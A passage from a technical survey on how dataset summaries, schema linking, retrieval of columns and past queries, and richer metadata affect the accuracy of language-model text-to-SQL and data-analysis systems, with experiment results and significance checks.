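Sometimes an analyst only needs to know whether an item is in the data at all, for example whether a certain customer appears in a list. A summary can answer such questions in less space than the list itself if it may occasionally be wrong. Suppose it must recognise all *n* items on the list, and may wrongly accept a small share ε of all other possible items. The minimum size follows from a counting argument:

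1. Let *u* be the number of possible items, and assume that it is enormous compared with *n*. Any one summary then accepts at most about ε*u* items.
2. A summary works for a list only if it accepts every item on that list. The chance that one randomly chosen item is among those it accepts is about ε, so the chance for a random list of *n* items is about ε^*n*.
3. One summary can therefore serve only about a share ε^*n* of all possible lists. Covering every list takes at least (1/ε)^*n* different summaries.
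4. With *b* bits there are 2^*b* summaries, so 2^*b* must be at least (1/ε)^*n*. Taking logarithms gives *b* ≥ *n* · log₂(1/ε).

At a 1% false positive rate, each item needs at least log₂(100), or about 6.64, bits, however long the item is. The minimum for 15,000 items is therefore about 99,700 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes. Tirmazi and colleagues give the same bound and note that a Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this task, needs only about 1.44 times the minimum, or 18 kilobytes here. The full list of web addresses takes up 910 kilobytes.

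Tirmazi and colleagues then compared this theory with a real product, Anthropic's compaction service. Many systems use compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary when the conversation nears the limit of the context window. The team gave the service the 15,000 addresses, using Claude Opus 4.8, with instructions that the summary would be used only to decide whether a given address was on the list. In each of three runs, they asked 200 such questions, half about addresses that were not on the list.

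The error rates were 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5%, no better than guessing. In the first run, the model failed to recognise 97% of the addresses on the list. The summaries had about 14,000 bits, a seventh of what a 1% error rate requires, so some mistakes were unavoidable. But a Bloom filter of the same size would be wrong about a third of the time, and the theoretical minimum at that size is about 26%. The model used the space to describe the addresses in general terms, such as fake PayPal pages, family history sites and pages about hockey in Montreal. That could help someone understand the list, but it is almost no help in determining whether a particular address is on it.

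This result comes from one service and one kind of question, and a different prompt or model might do better. A summary close to the minimum size would also be a long string of seemingly random characters, which the model would have to decode by calculation. Tirmazi and colleagues leave open whether a model could do that reliably, and suggest that a separate tool could hold the summary outside the context.

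Compaction can also drop instructions, which matters for data agents that work through many steps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, inserted standing instructions into long conversations, most of them about 100,000 tokens, and then shortened the conversations with several methods. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived, though results ranged from none to 98% depending on the method and the type of conversation. If a user's request to leave out cancelled sales disappears halfway through an analysis, later totals will include those sales without warning. Storing the instructions separately from the summary and adding them back afterwards raised survival to over 90%. The same approach should work for a dataset summary, which a system can store and reinsert unchanged.

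### Which questions can a summary answer?

A fixed summary can answer a question when the answer is already in it or follows from its figures. The summary of the sales table gives these results:

| Question | Answer from the summary alone |
|---|---|
| How many sales are in the table? | 50,000 |
| What share of sales came through the web? | 58% |
| What was the total value, including cancelled sales? | About $3.7 million |
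| How many web sales came from the northern region? | Somewhere between 0 and 15,500 |
| What was the median amount? | Unknown |
| How much did completed sales bring in? | Unknown |
| Did the customer cancel sale 31907? | Unknown |

The total is the mean multiplied by the number of rows. The number of web sales from the north is harder to work out because the summary describes each column separately. There are 29,000 web sales and 15,500 northern ones, but all or none of the northern sales might have come through the web. A model could multiply 58% by 31% and report about 9,000, but that is right only if customers in every region are equally likely to buy online. The figure would look reasonable even though nobody had computed it from the data. Revenue from completed sales is also hard to work out because the summary does not show whether the cancelled sales were large or small.

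Bolourani and colleagues took TAP4LLM, a 2024 method that gives the model a sample of rows, added statistics for each whole column, and doubled its token budget. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on one set of long tables rose from 24.8% to 35.4%, though the larger budget may explain part of that gain. On questions from BIRD, accuracy rose only from 15.5% to 16.4%, while statistics or rows chosen for each question brought it to 34.5%. The column statistics may have helped less on BIRD because its questions tend to include conditions, such as asking for the average price of one make of car after a certain year, which a column's overall average does not reflect.

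A longer summary could answer more of these questions. A count for every combination of region and channel would need only 12 numbers and would answer the question about web sales in the north. But adding status, rating and month would make 3,456 combinations, which still leave out amounts and individual customers. Each addition also uses more of the token budget, and extra metadata has lowered accuracy in some tests.

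It makes sense for the summary to include figures that people often ask for, along with the types, units, codes and ranges that a model needs to write correct code. To answer questions about single records, medians, or combinations of columns that nobody planned for, the model has to run a query on the data, which the summary can help it write.

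## How are the relevant columns, values and rows retrieved?

The summary of the sales table takes about 250 tokens for eight columns, or about 31 tokens per column. Many company databases have far more columns. The data warehouse used in *Query-Log-Informed Schema Descriptions and their Impact on Text-to-SQL* (Egorova, 2025), which belongs to the database company MotherDuck, has more than 2,730. At the same rate, a summary of that warehouse would take about 85,000 tokens, although a typical question needs only a few of the columns. Many systems therefore retrieve relevant material for each question instead of using one fixed summary.

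A person can check a fixed summary once, the provider can cache it, and the model gets the same facts for every question. Retrieval keeps the prompt short and can include details that would not fit in a general summary, such as the exact spelling of one product name. But the search can miss something, and the gaps are harder to notice because they change from question to question. Systems can also combine the two approaches, as ProSPy does by selecting the relevant parts of its stored profile for each question.

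### Searching for columns and values

A system can search for columns, individual values or whole rows. Chen, Miculicich and colleagues (2024), in *TableRAG*, search for the first two. Their example is the question "What is the average price for wallets?" To answer it, a program needs to know which columns hold the products and prices, and how the table spells "wallet". It can then compute the average from the full table. TableRAG works in four steps:

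1. A language model turns the question into search terms, such as "product" and "price" for column names and "wallet" for values.
2. One search compares the terms with the column names. For each term it returns the five closest columns, with their types and either their range or their three most common values.
3. Another search looks through a list of values, each paired with its column. The list holds each distinct value only once, so a column with a million rows but three different values adds three entries. If there are more than 10,000 entries, TableRAG keeps the most frequent ones.
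4. The model receives the results and writes code that runs on the full table.

The searches can compare words or meanings. BM25, a standard word-matching method, gives an entry a higher score for each word it shares with the search. Rare words count for more than common ones, repeating a word adds less each time, and long entries lose some points because they are more likely to match by chance. BM25 is fast and good at finding an order number or an unusual surname, but matching "tv" with "television" requires embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

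Embeddings worked better than BM25 in TableRAG. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the system correctly answered 49.2% of 130 questions about large tables using embeddings and 37.7% using BM25. Listing all the column names without any search gave 43.1%.

Some values are hard to find with either keyword or embedding search. Egorova mentions a column of chemical bond types that holds the symbols "=", "#" and "-". A keyword search for "double" won't match "=", and an embedding of a single symbol carries little meaning. For a column with so few values, it is safer to list and explain them all.

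### Why similar rows cannot give a total

Row retrieval treats each row as a short document and returns the rows that most resemble the question. This can work when one or two rows contain the answer, as when someone asks what a particular customer bought on a certain day, but it fails for totals, averages and proportions.

Suppose 2,500 of 50,000 sales came by phone, and someone asks what share that is. The correct answer is 5%. A search for the 20 rows most similar to the question will favour rows containing the word "phone", so perhaps all 20 will be phone sales. A model that treats them as typical would report 100%. Twenty random rows would be better, since on average one would be a phone sale, but there is a 36% chance that none would be. To calculate the total value of phone sales, the model would need all 2,500 phone sale rows, and 20 is less than 1% of them.

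Retrieving columns and values avoids this problem. The search only has to find the column "channel" and the value "phone", and a database can then count all the matching rows.

Chen and colleagues compared several ways of describing a table to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The tables in their two test sets average 79,000 rows (ArcadeQA) and 62,000 rows (BirdQA).

| What the model received | Needed values found, ArcadeQA | Accuracy, ArcadeQA | Accuracy, BirdQA |
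|---|---|---|---|
| The whole table, if it fit | – | 4.6% | 9.1% |
| All column names and types | 0% | 43.1% | 40.3% |
| 30 random rows | 66.5% | 42.3% | 34.7% |
| The most similar rows and columns, up to 30 of each | 62.8% | 37.7% | 39.6% |
| TableRAG's columns and values | 85.4% | 49.2% | 45.5% |

In every case the model could run code on the full table, so the retrieved rows served only as examples of what the table contained, not as data for calculations. On both test sets the model did better with column names alone. The comparison is somewhat unfair to row retrieval, which searched only roughly the first few hundred rows of each table to keep the amount of text processed comparable. TableRAG's lead over column names on ArcadeQA is also only eight questions.

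These are old models, but the distinction still matters: TableRouter, from 2026, also treats calculations and lookups differently.

### Measuring schema linking

To measure schema linking, researchers usually compare the tables and columns that a system chose with the ones in a reference query:

- Recall is the share of the needed items that the system found.
- Precision is the share of the items it returned that the question needs.
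- Strict recall is the share of questions for which it found every needed item.

Suppose someone asks how much completed web sales brought in. The query needs three columns: "amount", "status" and "channel". Three systems might return the following:

| Columns returned | Recall | Precision | Found everything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| amount, channel | 67% | 100% | No |
| amount, status, channel, region, sale_date | 100% | 60% | Yes |
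| All eight columns | 100% | 38% | Yes |

The system with perfect precision causes the worst error because it leaves out the "status" column. Without that column, the model may add up all web sales, including cancelled ones, and the query will run without any warning. The model may also substitute another column or invent one, such as "is_completed", though an invented column would cause an error message.

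Surplus columns are less dangerous, but they can distract the model. A surplus "sale_date" column, for example, might lead it to add a date filter that nobody asked for. The risk is greater when a surplus column resembles a needed one, such as "list_price" when the query needs "amount".

These measures depend on the reference query, which is often only one of several good solutions. In an example from Yang and colleagues, ProSPy reduced the 16 tables of the Sakila film rental database to six. These included every table in the reference query, so recall was 100%, but one of the six was not in that query, so precision was 83%. However, ProSPy's own solution joined all six tables, including the one that lowered its precision.

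### ProSPy and RSL-SQL on large databases

Yang and colleagues compared seven systems on Spider 2.0-Snow, a benchmark of 547 questions about large databases like those companies use. They re-ran the other systems with the same model and measured how well each one chose tables, but did not measure how well it chose columns.

| System | Strict recall | Recall | Precision | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
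| RSL-SQL | 97.88% | 99.16% | 30.53% | 238,500 |
| APEX-SQL | 94.98% | 97.94% | 53.67% | 574,500 |
| ReForce | 90.15% | 96.12% | 54.04% | 434,000 |
| LinkAlign | 88.80% | 94.87% | 23.10% | 79,000 |
| ProSPy | 88.22% | 93.84% | 86.02% | 409,300 |
| AutoLink | 79.92% | 85.52% | 22.90% | 79,800 |
| DSR-SQL | 74.90% | 81.75% | 68.18% | 283,400 |

RSL-SQL, a 2024 method, has the model write a draft query using the full schema, then uses the draft to choose which tables and columns to keep. It missed a needed table in about 2% of questions, but returned roughly two unneeded tables for every needed one.

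ProSPy splits the schema into batches that fit in the context window and prompts a model to remove irrelevant tables over several rounds, then does the same for columns. Only about one in seven of the tables it kept was unnecessary. However, it lost at least one needed table in about 12% of questions, more than five times as often as RSL-SQL. ProSPy made these errors even though its prompt states that wrongly keeping a table is better than wrongly removing one.

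ProSPy's selection is compact, but ProSPy used about 70% more tokens than RSL-SQL to find it. Schema linking took 70% of ProSPy's running time with Claude Opus 4.5 and 85% with the open model GLM-5. LinkAlign and AutoLink, which search with embeddings and refine the search as they go, used the fewest tokens but had the lowest precision.

The ranking may depend on the model and settings. *AutoLink* (2025) reports the best strict recall of any method at the time, but its system came sixth of seven in this comparison. Yang and colleagues, who built ProSPy, did not test it with RSL-SQL's selection in place of its own, so the comparison does not show which balance leads to more correct answers. Since a missing table usually ruins a query and an extra one usually does not, RSL-SQL's selection looks safer for a model that can ignore irrelevant tables.

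### Do strong models still need schema linking?

In *The Death of Schema Linking?*, Maamari, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) argue that the best models no longer need schema linking if the whole schema fits in the context window. To test the effect of irrelevant columns, they first gave 12 models every column they needed, then added irrelevant ones. With no irrelevant columns, the best and worst models differed in accuracy by about 14 percentage points. When 99% of the columns were irrelevant, the gap was about 28 points, because weaker models lost more accuracy.

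They then tried real schema linking on BIRD, where it also removed columns that the model needed. The most selective method had a precision of about 90% but found every needed column for only 77% of questions. The full schema had a precision of about 5% but included every needed column. Linking could help weaker models such as Llama 3.1 8B, but every method they tried made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate.

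Adding the most selective method to the complete text-to-SQL system lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 4.8 percentage points with three strong models. The test used only a tenth of BIRD's development questions, about 150, so the drop was four to seven questions.

A larger test at Google supports the same view. In *Is Long Context All You Need?*, Chung, Kakkar and colleagues (2025) varied the number of tables they gave Gemini 1.5 Pro for the BIRD questions. They measured execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the model's query returns the same result as the reference query.

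| Tables in the prompt | Recall | Execution accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most similar one | 45% | 38.0% | 2,003 |
| The seven most similar | 82% | 54.7% | 4,628 |
| All tables in the right database | 100% | 62.3% | 7,381 |
| All tables in every database | 100% | 62.6% | 72,620 |

Accuracy did not fall in the last row, even though fewer than 2% of the tables were relevant. But the first two rows used a simple embedding search across every database at once. The experiment shows that poor retrieval is worse than none, but it provides little evidence about careful retrieval.

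*Rethinking Schema Linking* (Nahid, Rafiei and colleagues, 2025) tested a more careful method that runs two searches. In one, a model selects relevant tables and then columns within them. In the other, it selects columns first and then the tables that contain them. The system keeps everything that either search finds. With GPT-4o-mini, this gave 90.6% recall and about 75% precision. Without the search that starts from columns, recall fell to 81.7%.

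They compared execution accuracy on BIRD with the full schema, their selection, and a "perfect" schema containing only what the reference query used:

| Model | Full schema | Retrieved schema | Perfect schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.7% | 51.1% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52.1% | 57.9% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 53.8% | 56.8% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.1% | 40.2% | 48.4% |

Retrieval improved all four models' scores by 3.0 to 5.8 points. The largest gains may be overstated, because the paper's separate scores for easy, moderate and hard questions imply gains of about four points for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The perfect schema tests how much irrelevant columns distract the model, but it also gives away part of the answer by showing the model exactly which columns to use.

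The results conflict less than they seem to. Maamari and colleagues mostly tested methods that dropped needed columns in 10% to 23% of questions, while Nahid and colleagues achieved fairly high recall and much better precision than supplying the full schema would. The models also differed, and three of the four that gained from retrieval were small or inexpensive. None of these experiments used a 2026 model, but if stronger models keep getting better at handling irrelevant columns, removing those columns should help less and less.

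Filtering a small schema can use more tokens than including the whole database, so saving tokens is not a good reason to filter one. The method from Nahid and colleagues makes six model calls and uses about 10,500 tokens per question, while CHESS makes 78 calls and uses about 340,000. Chung and colleagues included the whole database in about 7,400 tokens.

Both sides accept that large databases need some kind of selection. BEAVER, a benchmark built from real company data warehouses, averages 105 tables per database. Chung and colleagues found that some of their prompts for it exceeded even Gemini 1.5 Pro's limit of two million tokens. They also found that response time grew almost in proportion to prompt length.

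Systems may be able to shorten a large schema without deciding what is relevant. *Database Context Compression for Text-to-SQL on Real-World Large Databases* (2026) argues that the main obstacle with large databases is now how systems present them to the model, rather than the model's reasoning ability. Real databases repeat the same record-keeping columns in many tables and split one large table into many with identical columns. The paper's system rewrites this repetition more compactly before any question arrives, so each question needs only a lighter selection step.

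If the whole schema fits easily in the prompt, the evidence favours giving all of it to a strong model. For a larger schema, a system should include too many columns rather than too few, since the model can ignore extra columns but can't use any that are missing from the prompt.

### Retrieving past queries

Retrieving the right columns may not reveal how people use them. A football database from BIRD stores the "2016 season" as "2015/2016", and a query has to identify draws by comparing the two teams' goals. Logs of past queries often contain such conventions, and a system can search the logs whenever it receives a new question.

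Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *BIRD-History*, built a test of this with 1,393 questions. Their system breaks past queries into parts, such as filters, joins and formulas, and has a model describe each part in words. It then searches these descriptions with embeddings, and a model removes past queries that seem irrelevant. With the best of the four text-to-SQL systems they tried, execution accuracy was:

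- 54.3% without past queries
- 61.0% with the past queries that the search found
- 67.3% with exactly the right ones

The search found 83% of the needed information, but only 36% of what it returned was relevant. For a question about all the superheroes with the greatest strength, it returned 14 past queries, including one with the right method and one that sorted the heroes and took only the first. The model copied the second method, which would have left out any other heroes tied for first. Extra examples can therefore do more harm than extra columns, because the model may copy a complete but wrong method from them.

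This test probably overstates the benefit of real logs. Zhou and colleagues made the new questions by combining parts of the past queries, so the log always contained useful information. They also included only successful queries in the log, whereas real logs contain mistakes and abandoned attempts.

*Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* uses logs from Amazon, with about 500,000 queries on 240 tables. Searching by similarity can miss the relevant table when an employee asks about "approved time-off requests" and the table has a name like "f_pto_agg". The paper's system links each table to business terms such as "time-off" and records which tables past queries joined. It starts with the tables whose terms match the question, then follows these joins to find others that the query may need. On 35 questions, two data engineers preferred the system's queries in 70% of cases and those from an embedding search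 in 10%.

On BEAVER, 95.7% of the new system's queries ran, compared with 60.8% for the embedding search. BEAVER has no query logs, so the team built the links between tables from schema files. This result supports following links between tables, but does not show that logs are a good source of those links. A language model judge also preferred the new system's queries, but by a smaller margin, 45.5% to 34.0%.

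Query logs can also improve a fixed summary. Egorova counted how past queries used each column, including the usual filters and formulas, and turned the results into column descriptions. On questions about MotherDuck's warehouse, adding these descriptions to the schema raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 36% to 52%. They lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open model, from 18% to 8%, possibly because it handled the longer prompt poorly. On BIRD, where column names are clearer, Gemini's accuracy rose only two points. Describing the whole warehouse cost about $0.50, though the company would have to update the descriptions as its tables change.

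## Do summaries reduce errors in code and queries?

Researchers use ablations to test whether a summary helps. They remove or add one part of a system and compare the results on the same questions. The schema has by far the largest effect. In the test by Mishra and colleagues, almost no queries ran without one. Most other experiments start with a schema and measure what profiles and descriptions add to it. Those gains are often only a few percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from chance in a small test.

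The size of the gain also depends on the measure. Some experiments measure how often code fails to run, and others measure execution accuracy. Neither is a direct count of hallucinations, and a change that improves one may hardly affect the other.

### Charts and spreadsheets

In 2023, Dibia tested LIDA on 57 datasets. For each dataset, the system generated five questions and made one attempt to write code for a chart per question in each of several charting languages, giving 285 charts per language. Overall, 3.5% of the charts failed because of errors in the code.

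The ablation compared four conditions:

- no summary
- column names only
- the base summary, with types, statistics and sample values
- the base summary enriched with a language model's descriptions

Fewer charts failed with a summary than with column names alone. Enrichment made less difference, and its effect varied between charting languages.

This error rate counts only code that fails to run. If LIDA were asked to plot completed sales from the invented sales table and filtered on the word "completed", the filter would match no rows. The code would still run and draw an empty chart, which would count as a success. A revenue chart that labelled cents as dollars would also count as a success.

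That limit may explain why enrichment seemed to matter so little. A description can help a model choose the right column or unit, but code that uses the wrong column usually still runs. In notes on LIDA's design, Dibia calls richer summaries, including descriptions, "critical" to the quality of the questions and code. LIDA can use GPT-4 to score a chart's code from 1 to 10 on six aspects, such as whether it has bugs and transforms the data properly, but the ablation results cover only the error rate.

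*AIDABench* (2026) ran a similar comparison with 11 newer models, giving them spreadsheet tasks with and without a summary and averaging three runs per condition. Eight of the 11 models did worse without the summary, and the largest drops were among the smaller models. Removing the summary hurt question answering most consistently, followed by tasks that produce a file, while charts showed no clear trend. The result is only weak evidence that summaries help, because if the summary made no difference and each model were equally likely to do better or worse without it, at least eight of 11 would do worse about 11% of the time.

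### Queries that run but give wrong answers

An experiment with data from Intel shows how far the two measures can differ. In *Prompting Strategies for Enterprise Text-to-SQL*, Bouattour, Weiner and colleagues (2026) used 25 tables of measurements from people's computers, with technical column names that are hard to interpret. They took 30 queries that Intel's experts had written for their own work and had the experts describe each one as a question. GPT-4.1 then had to write a query for each question.

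The team tried three additions to the prompt or system. The first was descriptions of tables and columns from Intel's own documentation. The second was a set of worked examples, each pairing a question with its query. The third was an automatic check that looked for malformed queries and asked the model to try again. In the main test, the model received the schemas of exactly the tables it needed. The number of queries that ran but gave wrong answers follows from the accuracy and the number that failed:

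| Added to the schema | Right | Ran, but wrong | Failed to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 8 | 9 |
| Descriptions | 17 | 5 | 8 |
| Examples | 16 | 6 | 8 |
| Automatic check | 14 | 11 | 5 |
| Descriptions and check | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| Descriptions and examples | 25 | 3 | 2 |
| All three | 27 | 3 | 0 |

The descriptions led to four more right answers but prevented only one failed query, so counting failures alone misses most of their benefit. The check prevented four failures but produced only one more right answer, and the number of wrong answers that looked normal rose from eight to 11. For someone relying on the results, a wrong answer that looks normal could be worse than an error message.

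Descriptions also worked better when combined with the examples. Descriptions alone added four right answers and examples alone added three, but together they added 12. Bouattour and colleagues suggest that the model used the examples to work out how to structure a query and the descriptions to understand what the columns meant.

Descriptions helped more when the model also had to find the right tables. They raised accuracy from 43.3% to 63.3% when the model was given the ten tables that a search ranked most relevant, and from 36.7% to about 63% when it was given all 25. Descriptions may help a model reject a table with a misleading name, as well as use the right one.

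### Adding a profile or richer metadata

Intel's descriptions came from a detailed document that people had already written. Several other experiments test information that a system collects or writes automatically.

Yang and colleagues tested the ProSPy system with and without profiles on 110 random questions from Spider 2.0-Snow. The full system answered 54.5% correctly. Without profiles, accuracy fell by 6.4 points, or seven questions. Both versions had the benchmark's official metadata, so the test measured what profiles add to existing documentation. Profiles might help more with a database that has no documentation.

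ProSPy's accuracy depended more on using Python alongside SQL than on profiling. The system normally fetches data with SQL and finishes the analysis in Python. When the model had to do the whole analysis in SQL, accuracy fell by 19.0 points.

Wang and colleagues tested their system, MCI-SQL, on a much larger set, the 1,534 development questions from BIRD. GPT-4o alone answered 58.67% correctly. Selecting relevant columns and showing example values raised accuracy to 66.56%. Richer metadata, including value ranges, formats and relationships between columns, added another 2.80 points, or 43 questions. When the system wrote nine queries per question and took the most common result, the richer metadata added 2.29 points.

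The 2.80 points understate how much the whole summary helps, because the example values were added in the previous step. That step raised accuracy by 7.89 points, but it combined the example values with column selection, so the results do not show how much the values contributed.

In *AgentNLQ*, enriching the schema raised accuracy from 68.5% to 70.8% on 106 questions about a financial database, a difference of two or three questions. The team also removed a worked example from the prompt in that step, which may have hidden part of the benefit. Adding an example later raised accuracy by 1.1 points.

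*AgentNLQ* also compared two versions of its system on all 11 databases in BIRD's development set. The version with search and enriched metadata but no worked example reached 72.5% accuracy, four points higher than the version with a worked example but no search. Most of these databases were small enough for the whole enriched schema to fit in the prompt, so search probably had a limited effect.

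The gain varied by database. Accuracy rose from 55.7% to 67.4% on California Schools, which contains the charter school column that stores "yes" and "no" as 1 and 0. It rose from 67.6% to 81.4% on Toxicology, which stores chemical bond types as symbols. On Superhero, where the first version already scored 88.4%, it rose by less than one percentage point. This pattern is consistent with enrichment helping most with unclear names and codes, but other differences between the databases could also explain it.

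Shkapenyuk and colleagues entered a system in BIRD's public ranking that relied on profiling and an ordinary GPT-4o. It could not use query logs, because BIRD has none for its hidden test databases. The system ranked first for parts of September and November 2024 and again from March 2025 until at least late May. It led both with and without the hints BIRD supplies for each question. A model without special training could therefore compete with the best systems of the time when it had a good profile. But the ranking compares complete systems, and their prompts and methods differed in many other ways.

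### Which parts of a summary help most?

Wang and colleagues came closest to answering this by changing one part of MCI-SQL's metadata at a time. They used Mini-Dev, a smaller set of BIRD questions.

| Change to the metadata | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.5% |
| *Removed* | |
| Value formats and ranges | 62.0% |
| Similar and duplicate columns | 66.0% |
| Table descriptions | 66.5% |
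| Dependencies between columns | 67.0% |
| *Added* | |
| Minimum length of values | 66.5% |
| Number of rows | 66.0% |
| Number of missing values | 65.0% |

Removing formats and ranges hurt results the most. In one of the paper's examples, a school number is stored as "0040", so a filter on "40" finds nothing. Describing the column as "the school's charter number" would not prevent that mistake, but noting that all the values have four digits probably would. The team removed formats and ranges together, so the result does not show which mattered more.

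Dependencies made very little difference, although finding them took about 40% of the time needed to build the metadata. Every version kept column descriptions and example values because earlier research had found them useful, so the table cannot show whether formats matter more than descriptions.

Other experiments support including descriptions. When Bouattour and colleagues tested additions one at a time, descriptions gave the largest gain in nearly every setting. Wretblad and colleagues found that column descriptions, whether written by people or by models, raised accuracy for several models.

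The largest gains come from information chosen for a particular question. For BIRD, experts wrote hints explaining how the data relate to each question, such as that the position "center" appears as "C" in a basketball database. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (2023), the paper that introduced BIRD, compared models with and without these hints:

| Model | Without hints | With hints |
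|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 6.3% | 11.5% |
| ChatGPT | 24.1% | 37.2% |
| Claude 2 | 28.3% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 46.4% |

These models are old, and T5-Base is tiny by current standards, but the comparison is still useful because people benefited from the hints too. Human accuracy on BIRD's test questions rose from 72.4% without hints to 93.0% with them. Some facts about a database are hard to work out from the question and schema, however skilled the person or model is.

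A general summary probably won't match this gain because it must cover questions nobody has asked yet, and the model has to find the relevant line in it. Each hint contains only what its question needs and sometimes includes the formula for the answer.

### Could chance explain the differences?

A model may answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, even with the same prompt. In five runs on the same 106 questions, *AgentNLQ* scored between 73.6% and 76.4% with GPT-4o writing the queries, and between 71.7% and 77.4% with Claude Sonnet 3.7. Both ranges are wider than the 2.3-point gain from enrichment.

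When an experiment has a single run per condition, a simple test compares how many questions went from right to wrong with how many went from wrong to right. If the profile in ProSPy made no real difference, each changed question would be equally likely to go either way. Under that assumption, if seven questions changed without the profile, the chance of all seven changing in the same direction, whether to wrong or to right, would be 2/2^7, or 1.6%.

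But a net loss of seven could also mean that nine questions became wrong and two became right. In general, if *n* questions changed and *k* of them went against the overall trend, the chance of a split at least that uneven is:

*p* = 2 · [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *k*)] / 2^*n*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* questions from *n*. With 11 changes and two against the trend, *p* is 2 · (1 + 11 + 55) / 2,048, or 6.5%. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if *p* is below 5%.

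The published scores give only the net difference, but the formula shows how many changes could go against the trend before each result would no longer hold. The table uses an assumed sample of 200 questions for Mini-Dev, which would fit its scores because they are all multiples of half a point.

| Comparison | Questions | Net difference | Significant if no more than this many went against the trend |
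|---|---|---|---|
| MCI-SQL, richer metadata | 1,534 | 43 | About 200 |
| MCI-SQL, formats and ranges removed | 200 (assumed) | 11 | 7 |
| MCI-SQL, missing-value counts added | 200 (assumed) | 5 | Not significant in any case |
| ProSPy, profiles removed | 110 | 7 | 1 |
| *AgentNLQ*, enriched schema | 106 | 2 or 3 | Not significant in any case |
| Intel, descriptions with the right tables | 30 | 4 | Not significant in any case |
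| Intel, descriptions with all tables | 30 | 8 | 2 |

The gain from MCI-SQL's richer metadata is the least likely to be due to chance, which would be a plausible explanation only if results had changed on more than 400 questions, over a quarter of the set. The effect of formats and ranges is also probably real, though less certain. ProSPy's result is weaker, since it would not be statistically significant if just two questions had improved without the profile.

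At Intel, the effect of descriptions alone is uncertain when the model has the right tables. Descriptions and examples together had a much clearer effect, raising the number of right answers from 13 to 25. That increase is statistically significant regardless of how many answers changed from right to wrong.

A result that fails this test may still reflect a real effect. With 30 questions, the test will usually miss a change that improves one answer in ten. The experiments also point in the same direction despite using different data and models, which is encouraging. But teams may be less likely to publish an addition that didn't help, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

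### When more metadata lowers accuracy

Adding row counts, missing-value counts or value lengths to MCI-SQL's metadata lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 2.5 points. None of these drops is statistically significant on its own if the test had 200 questions. Some of the original version's lead could also be luck if Wang and colleagues chose that version because it scored highest on these questions.

They think current models struggle to use so much information at once, and expect later models to do better. Their tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Similarly, query-log descriptions in Egorova's experiment helped Gemini 2.5 Flash but made the smaller Qwen2.5-32B much less accurate. In AIDABench, by contrast, the smaller models lost the most when the summary was missing. A weak model may need the basic facts more than a strong one does, but have more trouble with a long list of them.

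Missing-value counts could also lower the score by leading the model to add a condition that excludes rows with missing values. BIRD's reference queries often have no such condition, and MCI-SQL has a rule against adding one unless the question asks for it. A query with this condition could therefore return a different result and count as wrong.

The same rule can cause errors. MCI-SQL gave a wrong query when asked which country the oldest racing driver comes from. The reference query sorts the drivers by date of birth and leaves out those without one. MCI-SQL's query differs only in keeping them. The database program, SQLite, puts missing dates first, so MCI-SQL's query can return the country of a driver whose age is unknown. Telling the model that some dates are missing would help here.

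Removing missing-value counts from every summary because of the Mini-Dev result would therefore be a mistake. In the sales table, 62% of the ratings are missing, and anyone who reports the average rating needs to know that. The row count and each column's shortest value are easier to leave out, since a model can look them up when it needs them.

No single summary was best for every question. With one query per question, MCI-SQL scored 69.87% with a short summary containing only descriptions and example values, and 72.03% with the full summary. It reached 74.96% when it wrote eight queries from the short summary and nine from the full one and chose the most common result. Voting among queries from a single summary reached at most 72.29% with the short one and 73.60% with the full one. Each summary apparently led to some right answers that the other missed, although writing 17 queries per question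 takes a lot of computation.

### Why execution accuracy is an indirect measure

Execution accuracy catches many silent failures that an error rate misses, such as the empty result from filtering charter schools on "Y". But it does not show why an answer was wrong, so a higher score could come from fewer invented values or from better reasoning about the question.

Wang and colleagues sorted MCI-SQL's remaining mistakes by the step that caused them. They traced 26.9% to choosing columns and 40.9% to writing the main query, often because the model misunderstood the business rules. The other 32% involved details such as how to handle missing values and which columns to return, where a model can lose points without having invented anything. For one question, about the patients with the highest bilirubin level, the model's query returned the same kinds of information as the reference query but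 in a different order.

A hallucination can also go unnoticed if the query's result happens to match the reference result. Suppose the correct answer to "How many phone sales did customers cancel on this day?" is zero. A query that filters on the nonexistent status "cancelled" also returns zero, so it is scored as correct. BIRD's experts reduced this problem by changing questions whose reference query returned no valid result, but a count of zero can be a valid result.

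The reference answers are often wrong. Wang and colleagues had ten graduate students check BIRD's development set, and they corrected 412 of the 1,534 items. Some had the wrong query, while others had an unclear question or one that the database could not answer. With no change to the system, MCI-SQL's single-query score rose from 72.03% to 77.70% on the corrected set, about twice the gain from its richer metadata.

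Some of these errors mean that better grounding can lower execution accuracy, because a model loses points for using the information it received. In one BIRD database about fuel purchases, the documentation defines total price as amount multiplied by price, but the reference query for a question about the average total price at Czech petrol stations averages the price column alone. *AgentNLQ* followed the definition and was marked wrong. After the team corrected such cases, its score on that database rose from 65.6% to 71.9%.

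Looser scoring, by contrast, can accept ambiguous results. *AgentNLQ* uses GPT-4o to judge its answers, and counts a result as correct if it contains the reference answer along with other values. This is fair when a query returns a player's height as well as the requested name. But if the answer is 71, a result containing both 71 and 72 also counts, and a user might not know which number to believe. The judge agreed with people on 98% of the answers in two checks, but the people used the same categories, so their agreement doesn't show that the categories are strict enough. Accuracy in *AgentNLQ* is therefore not directly comparable with execution accuracy in the other experiments.

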